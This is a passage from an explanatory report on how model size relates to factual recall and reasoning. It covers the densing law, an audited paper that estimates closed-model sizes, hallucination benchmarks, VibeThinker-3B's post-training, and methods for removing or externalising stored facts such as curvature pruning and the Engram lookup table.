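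The same pattern holds for computer scientists. Citation counts and a related measure of academic standing together explain only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognise a researcher. Models recognise researchers much more often when their names are attached to a popular software tool, probably because tutorials and course notes repeat those names. These results agree with the laboratory finding that a network needs many exposures to a fact to learn it.

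### The densing law

Better training might also let models of a fixed size recall more facts every year. Small models have improved in other ways, and *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how fast.

They define a model's *capability density* as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model trained with a fixed reference method would need to reach the same score. If a model with 2 billion parameters gets the same score as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

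To work out effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted a curve that relates a model's size to how well it predicts the correct answers to test questions. Most of these models were too small to score better than chance, so the researchers used larger released models to fit a second curve, which relates the quality of those predictions to test scores. Together, the curves give the expected score for a reference model of any size, so they can also be used to find the effective size that matches a given score.

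Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B (February 2024) matched Mistral-7B (September 2023) with about a third of the parameters. A later version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

The law is based mostly on abilities other than recalling facts. Only one of the five tests in the 2024 version, a broad exam called MMLU, concentrates on knowledge, and the others cover logic, mathematics and programming. The law also isn't about compute. The effective sizes assume that the reference model trains on a trillion tokens. A small model trained on ten trillion tokens would usually count as denser even if its developers had improved nothing else, but its training would have taken ten times as much compute as training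 it on one trillion. The law therefore doesn't show that the compute needed for a given ability halves every few months.

Li tested whether recall follows the same trend, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li predicted each model's accuracy from the logarithm of its size and its release date. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.3 percentage points a month, or 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no gain. Google's Gemma models are typical. The 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 scored 42.8% and 46.5%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 47.0%.

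The interval allows for slow progress, since at its upper end effective size for recall would double about every 14 months. Li also measured the average trend, whereas the densing law describes the best models at any given time. Still, reasoning scores rose much faster. Li collected developers' published scores for 30 open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. At a fixed model size, those scores rose by about 2 points a month, compared with 0.03 points for SimpleQA.

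Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, matched GPT-5 at medium effort on a general index of ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. But on Li's questions, it scored 51.8% to GPT-5's 76.5%, with both models reasoning before they answered. The gap was wider at level 5, where Qwen scored 17% to GPT-5's 83%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's size, but GPT-5 is almost certainly much larger than Qwen.

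The gap in general ability between small and large models has kept narrowing. Willison (2026) noted in August that, on the same company's index, Qwen 3.8 27B scored within one point of two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. However, Li's line predicts recall of about 47% for a 27-billion-parameter model and 76% for one with 1.7 trillion.

### The audit and the revised estimates

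Li mainly wanted to use the line in reverse, to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated widely online. Two outside researchers then reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

One problem was an undisclosed scoring floor. The first version deducted a point for every wrong answer to discourage guessing. Small models guess a lot on the hardest levels, so their scores there could fall below zero. The paper stated that negative scores would stand, but Li's code raised them to zero. This lifted the totals of small models and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, each extra point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the size estimates for the highest-scoring models became far too large.

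The other problem was ambiguous or wrong questions. The auditors flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly because several researchers had the same name. One question asked for the highest mountain in Bangladesh, and newer surveys suggest it is a different peak from the one in Li's answer key.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Removing the floor also reduced the R² for open models from 0.92 to 0.82. The auditors took the size of the change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion as a reliable figure.

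The finding about time held when the auditors repeated the analysis with and without the floor, with adjustments for developer and model family, and without the open landmark models. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, whereas the densing law implies about 1.2. A growing tendency to refuse is unlikely to have hidden a large gain in recall, because the first version penalised wrong answers but not refusals.

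Li accepted the criticism. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed them before Li posted them. Li had also chosen the scoring settings that gave the highest R². In the reply, Li gave estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters depending on the settings, and conceded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

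The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't fall below zero and a floor makes no difference. Li also removed 89 doubtful questions and now gives a size range for each closed model, such as 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. An AI agent again did most of the work, and some errors remain. For example, the estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is about 490 billion parameters in the discussion of outliers but 86 billion in the full results. But developers publish the sizes of open models, so the evidence that larger open models recall more doesn't depend on the estimates for closed ones.

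### Knowing a fact and declining to guess

In the revised scoring, a model that admits it doesn't know gets the same score as one that answers wrongly, so a cautious model can seem to know less than it does. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51%. At level 5, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Li thinks most of the difference in scores comes from these refusals, but can't prove that the newer model still knows the answers.

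*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures recall and guessing separately. The test, built at Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models can't use search tools, and the instructions tell them that it is better to admit ignorance than answer wrongly.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. A combined index is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it ranges from −100 to 100. If two models each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, and one answers the other 60 wrongly, that model has a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −20. If the second model declines 50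 and gets 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 17% and its index is 30.

Among open models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly increased with size, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that two very large models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, had the highest accuracy among open models. But Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models on the combined index because it guessed less often. Among closed models, GPT-5 at high effort answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.5 Haiku (39% versus 16%) but had a higher hallucination rate (81% versus 26%).

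Developers seem able to reduce guessing a great deal through training. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A model with few parameters might therefore learn to recognise what it doesn't know, even if it can't store the missing facts.

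The highest accuracy has also risen quickly, from 39% in November 2025 to 68% for Claude Fable 5.1 in the October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis. Most developers of leading closed models don't disclose how large the models are, so outsiders can't tell how much of this gain came from more parameters and how much from better training. Grok 4, which tied with GPT-5 for the highest accuracy in 2025, is an exception. According to Artificial Analysis, Elon Musk has said that it has 3 trillion parameters, which is within the range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion that Li estimates from its recall.

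## How much reasoning fits in a small model?

Released models of a given size have barely improved at recalling facts since 2023, but their scores on reasoning tests have risen quickly. One of the clearest examples is VibeThinker-3B, a dense model with 3 billion parameters that the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. It does about as well in competition mathematics as models more than 200 times its size.

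### How Sina Weibo trained it

The developers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open Alibaba model for programming, instead of pretraining a model themselves. They focused on post-training, which *VibeThinker-3B* describes in four stages.

In the first stage, the model learned by imitation. The developers collected problems with answers that a program could check, rewrote them to make new ones, and had stronger models solve each problem several times. They kept several correct solutions to the same problem so that the model would learn more than one approach. They trained the model on the whole collection five times, then twice more on a harder part of it. This part contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that the developers' earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least three-quarters of the time.

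The second stage was reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the correct ones or ran the code. Problems the model solved about half the time got the most weight, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves. The mathematics round ended with a phase that moved a little of the reward from long correct solutions to short ones, to make the model more concise without making it less accurate.

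*VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, a commentary on the report, points out that training on one subject after another can erase some of what the model learned earlier. To address this in the third stage, the developers gathered correct solutions from the versions of the model produced by each round and trained a single model to imitate them. They preferred correct solutions that this model would have been unlikely to write. In the fourth stage, they used reinforcement learning again, this time to teach the model to follow instructions such as those on format and length.

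### Scores beside much larger models

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
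| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

The first two tests are mathematics, the next two are programming, and GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions. AIME, an American school competition, is now so easy for the best models that it no longer separates them. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative because its 400 problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. VibeThinker-3B scored within two points of DeepSeek V3.2 on it. SmolLM3, which is the same size as VibeThinker-3B, scored 48 points lower. On this test, training affected scores far more than a 200-fold difference in size did.

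The developers also tried using more computation on each problem. The model writes 32 solutions, picks out five key claims from each and tries to refute them. Each solution then gets a vote on the final answer, weighted by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one refuted claim gets about a third of a vote (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With this method, the score on IMO-AnswerBench rose to 80.6.

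A model could also score highly because its training data included the test problems. This is a particular worry for models built on Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data seems to have included some older mathematics tests. The developers removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, and they also tested VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026. The contests took place after training had finished, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, so the model can't simply have remembered the answers. Each model made 128 submissions, four for each of the four problems in each contest. VibeThinker-3B passed 123, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

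*VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* notes that the rival models' scores in its main tests come from separate reports and leaderboards rather than from one set of tests run under the same conditions. This makes the comparison with larger models less reliable. The developers also didn't measure how much each training stage contributed.

The difference in total size also overstates the difference in computation, because many of the large models are mixture-of-experts models. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which scores 80.9 on IMO-AnswerBench, uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for any one token. That is less than six times as many as VibeThinker-3B uses.

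VibeThinker-3B also falls behind on at least one reasoning test. On OJBench, a harder set of competition programming problems, it scored 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which is nearly as large as the gap on GPQA Diamond. Missing facts are unlikely to explain most of the OJBench gap, because competition problems usually state what the program has to do.

### A compact core and broad coverage

The developers explain their results with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that solving checkable problems relies on a few general procedures, such as searching for a solution, testing it against the conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. A network can use the same procedures on many problems, so they fit into a compact core. Knowledge has no such core, because knowing one person's birth date doesn't help with anyone else's, so covering more of the world takes more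 parameters. They say this is also true of general-purpose competence, which includes dealing with rare situations. They don't claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a large general one.

The mathematics scores and most of the programming scores support the first half of the hypothesis. The developers' only evidence for the second half is the model's lower score on GPQA Diamond, which they treat as a test of knowledge.

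GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with more than half an hour of web access on average. If the questions only called for isolated facts, people with a search engine should have done much better. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 of these questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

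*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a version of the test without answer options. One question asks which energy difference would let someone clearly distinguish two energy levels, and anything well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is correct. To answer it, a model needs one relation and a short calculation. The relation is standard in quantum mechanics textbooks, so a small model has probably seen it many times.

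Scores on GPQA Diamond also don't track size as closely as recall does. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points, though it does worse on all the mathematics and programming tests in the table. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion. On Li's test of obscure facts, the fitted line predicts 42% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 69% for one with 671 billion. GPQA scores have also risen quickly among models of the same size, while recall has hardly changed. VibeThinker-3B's weakness in science may therefore have as much to do with its training, which started from a base model that specialises in code, as with its size.

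Still, GPQA Diamond does seem to measure some knowledge. The method with 32 solutions removed about half of VibeThinker-3B's errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of its errors on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because a model can't recover a missing fact by checking its own work. It also removed only 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, though, so missing facts are not the method's only limit. Two other papers report that extra thinking does not reliably help on GPQA. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that methods that work in mathematics may carry over less well to other sciences, and *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that asking models to reason step by step hasn't consistently raised their scores. GPQA Diamond thus mixes knowledge with reasoning, and a low score could reflect a lack of either. A test of pure recall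 would be more informative, but the developers did not report one. Li's results and the laboratory measurements of capacity are stronger evidence that storing more knowledge takes a larger model.

### Longer sums need larger models

If reasoning needs only a small model, extra parameters should make little difference on tasks that require no facts. Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested five models on such tasks in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and belong to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which DeepSeek made by training smaller open models on the outputs of its 671-billion-parameter R1.

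The simplest task was to add a list of whole numbers between 0 and 100. The others were to check whether brackets match, to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and to find the item at a given position in a list. Laber and colleagues varied the length of each problem from 2 items to 500 and generated 100 problems of each length. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length:

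p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p(n) is the chance of solving a problem with n items, p₀ is the accuracy on very short problems, and p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very long ones. A larger ν means that accuracy falls more slowly as problems get longer, so the model can handle longer problems. For addition, ν was about 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, the smallest model would add 50 numbers correctly about 15% of the time and the largest about 87%.

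A model would produce the same kind of curve if it had the same small chance of a mistake at every number, because its chance of finishing without one would shrink exponentially with the length of the list. On this assumption, the smallest model makes a mistake about once in 26 numbers and the largest about once in 364. The larger model can add longer lists by making fewer mistakes, without needing to know a better method of addition.

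Across the five models, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% credible interval of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the manageable length by about 1.6. In the other three tasks, the manageable length also grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Larger models' correct solutions were about as long as those of the smaller ones.

A model a tenth of the size would have room for about a tenth as many facts. Based on the figures for addition, it could handle lists about a fifth as long. Cutting size would therefore greatly reduce both knowledge and this kind of reasoning, but it would reduce knowledge more.

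Other causes may explain some of the effect. Four of the models started from Qwen models and the largest from a Llama model, so they differ in more than size. All of them learned from R1 rather than through the kind of intensive training that produced VibeThinker-3B. Laber and colleagues also counted a problem as wrong if the model hadn't finished reasoning after 75,000 tokens, and in the brackets task the smaller models often gave no answer.

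A small model that doesn't finish its reasoning may still be able to solve the problem. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters and tends to get stuck in loops when it reasons. Given 4,096 tokens per problem, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 test and scored 15.4%. Syed then trained between 140 and 139,750 of its parameters, chosen for their influence on the model's own correct answers to other problems. This took 2 to 9 minutes on one chip and raised accuracy to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen parameters raised it to only 16.3%.

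Most of the edit worked like adding three fixed lists of numbers to the network's internal signals, and adding such lists to the original model gave the same accuracy as an edit of this kind. The lists are the same for every problem, so they can hardly contain much mathematics, and the ability to solve the problems must mostly have been in the network already. Syed's method brought accuracy to 62.2% when combined with an earlier edit by GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, and given a budget of about 32,000 tokens. A poor score from a small model is therefore weak evidence of what a network of that size could do.

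### Answering at once and thinking first

Another way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to ask a model the same question twice, once with instructions to answer immediately and once with instructions to think first. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu measure knowledge by the accuracy of the immediate answers, and reasoning by the change in accuracy after thinking. They tested 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mainly on the MMLU exam. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

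| Model | Correct at once | Correct after thinking | Wrong answers that thinking fixed | Right answers that thinking spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |

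Accuracy on immediate answers rose by 25.6 points from the smallest Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one. Thinking before answering lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 3.9 points and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's by 1.5, an improvement of only 5.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at both knowledge and reasoning, but that knowledge improves more, and that most of the gain in reasoning comes between about 1 and 8 billion parameters.

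Small models' main problem was that thinking often made their correct answers wrong. This happened to more than half of LLaMA 1B's correct answers but only 7% of LLaMA 70B's. The share of wrong answers that thinking fixed rose much less with size, but it rose sharply with training. Thinking fixed 34% of Qwen 32B's wrong answers and 55% of QwQ 32B's. The two models are the same size, but QwQ has had reinforcement learning for reasoning. Reasoning training at a fixed size raised the share of wrong answers fixed more than a 20-fold increase in parameters did.

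The method probably exaggerates the contrast between knowledge and reasoning. Yang and colleagues count immediate answers as knowledge, but some involve reasoning, since a network can do short calculations without writing them down. Larger models also have less room to improve by thinking because they get more questions right the first time. In mathematics, for example, thinking added 27.6 points for Qwen 7B and only 13.9 for Qwen 32B, but this doesn't mean the larger model reasons worse. The finding about QwQ is more reliable because it comes from comparing two models of the same size with similar immediate scores.

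### Why small networks miss rare skills

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of what the extra parameters do during training. They start from a standard formula for how badly a model predicts text:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other quantities are constants. More text shrinks the last term but leaves A/N^α unchanged. If the formula holds for very long training, a small model can't learn some of what a large one learns, no matter how much text it is trained on.

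To find out what the small model misses, Huang and colleagues studied a simple network that learns 32 prediction tasks at once. Each task has many features, some of which matter more than others to the right answer, but the network has room for only a limited number across all tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

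Suppose one task appears 100 times as often as another, and within each task the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The tenth feature of the common task has a strength of 1/100, so it counts exactly as much as the first feature of the rare one. A network with room for nine features would use them all for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, even though it has enough room to learn the rare task if that were the only one.

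The same competition occurs over the course of training. An example of a rare task moves the parameters slightly in the right direction, but many examples of common tasks follow before the next rare one appears. A small network is still learning features of the common tasks, so those examples keep changing the same parameters and erase the gain. A larger network has already learned most of the common features, so the updates from common tasks become weak and the small gains on the rare task can add up.

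Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplying all the missed examples at once, so that every network trained on the same number overall. Narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept much of it.

They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added examples of two invented tasks. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order of the tokens and predict how any two compare. In the other, it had to learn a form of addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. They included half of the 10,000 possible pairs in training and used the other half to test whether the model had learned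 the rule or only memorised examples.

Task examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 in each batch of text to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and also answered correctly on pairs they had never seen. When Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but grouped them into bunches spaced further apart, the models learned less. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pushed the relevant parameters, more or less at random, along the same direction as updates from the task, while in a model with a billion parameters they hardly affected that direction.

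Rare skills need a larger model, as rare facts do, so these results count against a simple division in which only facts need size. *VibeThinker-3B* partly allows for this by grouping rare situations with knowledge. But on Huang and colleagues' account, the number of parameters a skill needs depends on how often it appears in training and on what else the network has to learn, so it isn't a fixed property of the skill.

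Developers can therefore make up for a model's small size by showing it a skill more often, which Huang and colleagues suggest might be more efficient than training a larger model. Post-training does this on a large scale. Olympiad problems are a tiny part of ordinary web text, but they make up much of VibeThinker-3B's training data after pretraining, which may be why it could learn to solve them with so few parameters. However, developers must know in advance which skills they want and have enough examples of them, and capacity used for one skill may not be available for another.

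Repetition also helps a network learn rare facts, but the network usually gains more from learning a skill. Storing the order of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits and is enough to answer all 10,000 comparisons in the OLMo experiment, while storing each answer separately could take up to 10,000 bits. A list of random facts can't be compressed this way.

Huang and colleagues didn't test language models with more than 4 billion parameters, or small models trained on far more text than usual for their size, as many released ones are. They varied task complexity only in the simple network. They also say their explanation doesn't fully account for why size helps, since some networks may be too small to represent a skill at all.

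In models that answer questions about pictures, some visual skills depend on size more than knowledge does. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2026) shrank the language model inside such models from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion. Scores on knowledge questions and general questions fell only modestly, but performance fell by 48% on locating objects in a picture and by 38% on judging which images look alike. The researchers suspect that looking at pictures involves many different skills, and that a small network can learn only some of them. They recovered some of the loss by making the training more uniform, teaching the model to describe whatever details a question calls for.

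### Checkable answers and familiar subjects

Small models do best on problems that state nearly everything needed to solve them and have answers a program can check. Checkable answers suit reinforcement learning and let developers discard bad training examples. Competition mathematics and programming also have many practice problems. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* (February 2026) gives an early example, MobileLLM-R1, which has 950 million parameters and scored 15.5% on AIME. A general-purpose model 1.5 times its size scored 0.6%. According to the essay, most such evidence comes from mathematics, and reasoning in other subjects may not fit into small models as well.

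Even within mathematics, a high score on IMO-AnswerBench doesn't show that a model can write a valid proof, because the test marks only the final answer.

Small models look less promising in subjects that mix inference with specific facts. In Yang and colleagues' study, thinking before answering raised Qwen models' accuracy by 21 to 40 points on a mathematics test, but on a medical exam the effect ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 14.3. Across all 15 models, thinking slightly lowered average accuracy in law, history and political science. Yang and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, which thinking can't supply. Most of their models are older and had no special training in reasoning, so a newer small model might do better, but nobody has yet shown one that reasons about law or medicine as well as VibeThinker-3B does about mathematics.

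It is also unclear how well small models can judge their own work. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* says they cannot tell when they are wrong, but it gives no measurements. VibeThinker-3B gained several points in mathematics by checking its own claims, so it must have some ability to spot errors there. It is unknown whether this ability carries over to questions without a definite answer. The model's developers didn't train it to use tools or to work as a programming agent, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle longer tasks.

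These tests also do not show how well a small model performs on an unfamiliar kind of problem. The LeetCode contests come closest because their problems were new, but they were still short programming puzzles of a kind the model was trained on.

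## Can knowledge be separated from reasoning and stored elsewhere?

Unlike competition problems, most real tasks depend on facts they don't state, so a small model would have to get many of those facts from somewhere else. Developers could move facts into a lookup table that takes little compute to use, or have the model search for documents as it works. They could also try to remove unneeded facts from a trained network. How well any of this works depends on how closely facts and reasoning are linked inside the network.

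### Where a network keeps its facts

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trace the idea that feed-forward blocks work as memories to a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues. In simplified form, a feed-forward block computes

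FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the current token in its context. Each *key* k detects a pattern, and x · k is large when x matches it. The function f suppresses weak matches. Each key has a *value* v, which the block adds to its output in proportion to the match. For example, one key might respond to mentions of the Eiffel Tower, and its value might make "Paris" a more likely next word.

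Later researchers found single units that seemed to store particular facts. They also learned to change a fact by editing feed-forward blocks, without retraining the network.

Attention blocks can store facts too, so facts don't necessarily sit in a separate part of the network. Allen-Zhu and Li built networks without feed-forward blocks, and these stored about as many facts as ordinary ones. Real networks also seem to spread what they memorise over many parameters, which makes the memorised material hard to remove.

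### Removing what a network has memorised

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, looked for a way to separate knowledge from reasoning within blocks instead of between them. Their method uses *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its parameters move away from their trained values.

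If a network has memorised a passage word for word, a small change to the parameters involved can ruin its recall, so the curvature for that passage is high. But different passages depend on different combinations of parameters. If one combination has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is only 0.01. A combination that has a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Averaging over many texts therefore gives a curvature near zero for the parts of the network used to recite particular passages, and a much higher curvature for the parts that many texts share.

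Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages by running about 20 million tokens through a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters. In just three of the model's 32 layers, they split the parameters of the feed-forward blocks into components. They kept the most curved components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
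| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Reasoning survived and recitation almost disappeared, with recall of facts in between. Apart from the result for arithmetic, this order roughly fits Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core. In a word problem about three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised parts of the network that few other tasks use. This loss would matter little for a model with access to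 a calculator.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on which person runs which company but barely changed on the largest city in each country. Very common facts may therefore share parameters with general skills. That would suit a cognitive core, which needs some common knowledge for reasoning.

Recall fell even though all the edits were in layers 23 to 25. This fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' finding that knowledge is mainly in a network's lower layers and reasoning mainly in its higher ones.

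The edited model is still far from a core without knowledge, since it kept at least three-quarters of its score on most factual questions. It also became worse at predicting language in general, with perplexity on ordinary text rising from 19.0 to 22.8, and it didn't get smaller. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring memorised text back, and they caution that the flat components may contain sophisticated mechanisms as well as memories. They mention smaller models that specialise in reasoning as a possibility to explore.

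They also trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels, and then applied the edit. The classifier could learn the random labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5% of the randomly labelled photographs, down from 82%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So memorised material can hide an ability a network already has, at least when the material is false.

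*Digital Metabolism* (Peng, Fang and Sun, 2026) proposes taking forgetting much further. It hypothesises that facts and logic compete for the same parameters, and that developers must make a network unlearn facts before they can extract a "pure neural logic core" from it.

### A lookup table inside the model

Developers can store facts separately from the start instead of removing them after training. Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, do this with a system called Engram.

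They start from the observation that networks spend several layers recognising familiar names. In an analysis they reproduce, a network reads the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first two layers represent only a country in the United Kingdom. By the fifth layer, the network represents the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and only in the sixth does it represent Diana. Since the phrase nearly always means the same thing, the network could look it up instead. Engram works as follows:

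1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token.
2. At each point in the text, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two short sequences.
3. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any input into a seemingly random number, converts each sequence into a row number in a table. There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. Engram therefore uses eight tables for each sequence length, each with a different formula. Two sequences that share a row in one table are very unlikely to share one in all eight.
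4. Each row holds numbers that the model learned in training. Engram joins the rows it finds into one long list.
5. A gate compares this list with the network's current state, which reflects the wider context, and decides how much of it to let through.

The gate computes a number α between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's state and k is a version of the retrieved list, both rescaled to a standard size and each with d entries. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Engram multiplies the retrieved information by α before adding it to the network's state. If the rows don't fit the context, perhaps because another sequence shares them, α is close to 0 and they have little effect. Cheng and colleagues found that α tended to be high at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

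The table's rows are parameters that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, not database entries that people could read or check. But each token uses only a few rows, so a larger table needs almost no extra arithmetic.

Cheng and colleagues tested what share of the spare (inactive) parameters in a mixture-of-experts model should go to the table instead of to experts. They trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion total parameters, changing only the split. At both sizes, the models did best with 20% to 25% of the spare parameters in the table. With about 60% in the table, they did about as well as with none. They did worse with all of the spare parameters in the table, because the table can't do processing that depends on context.

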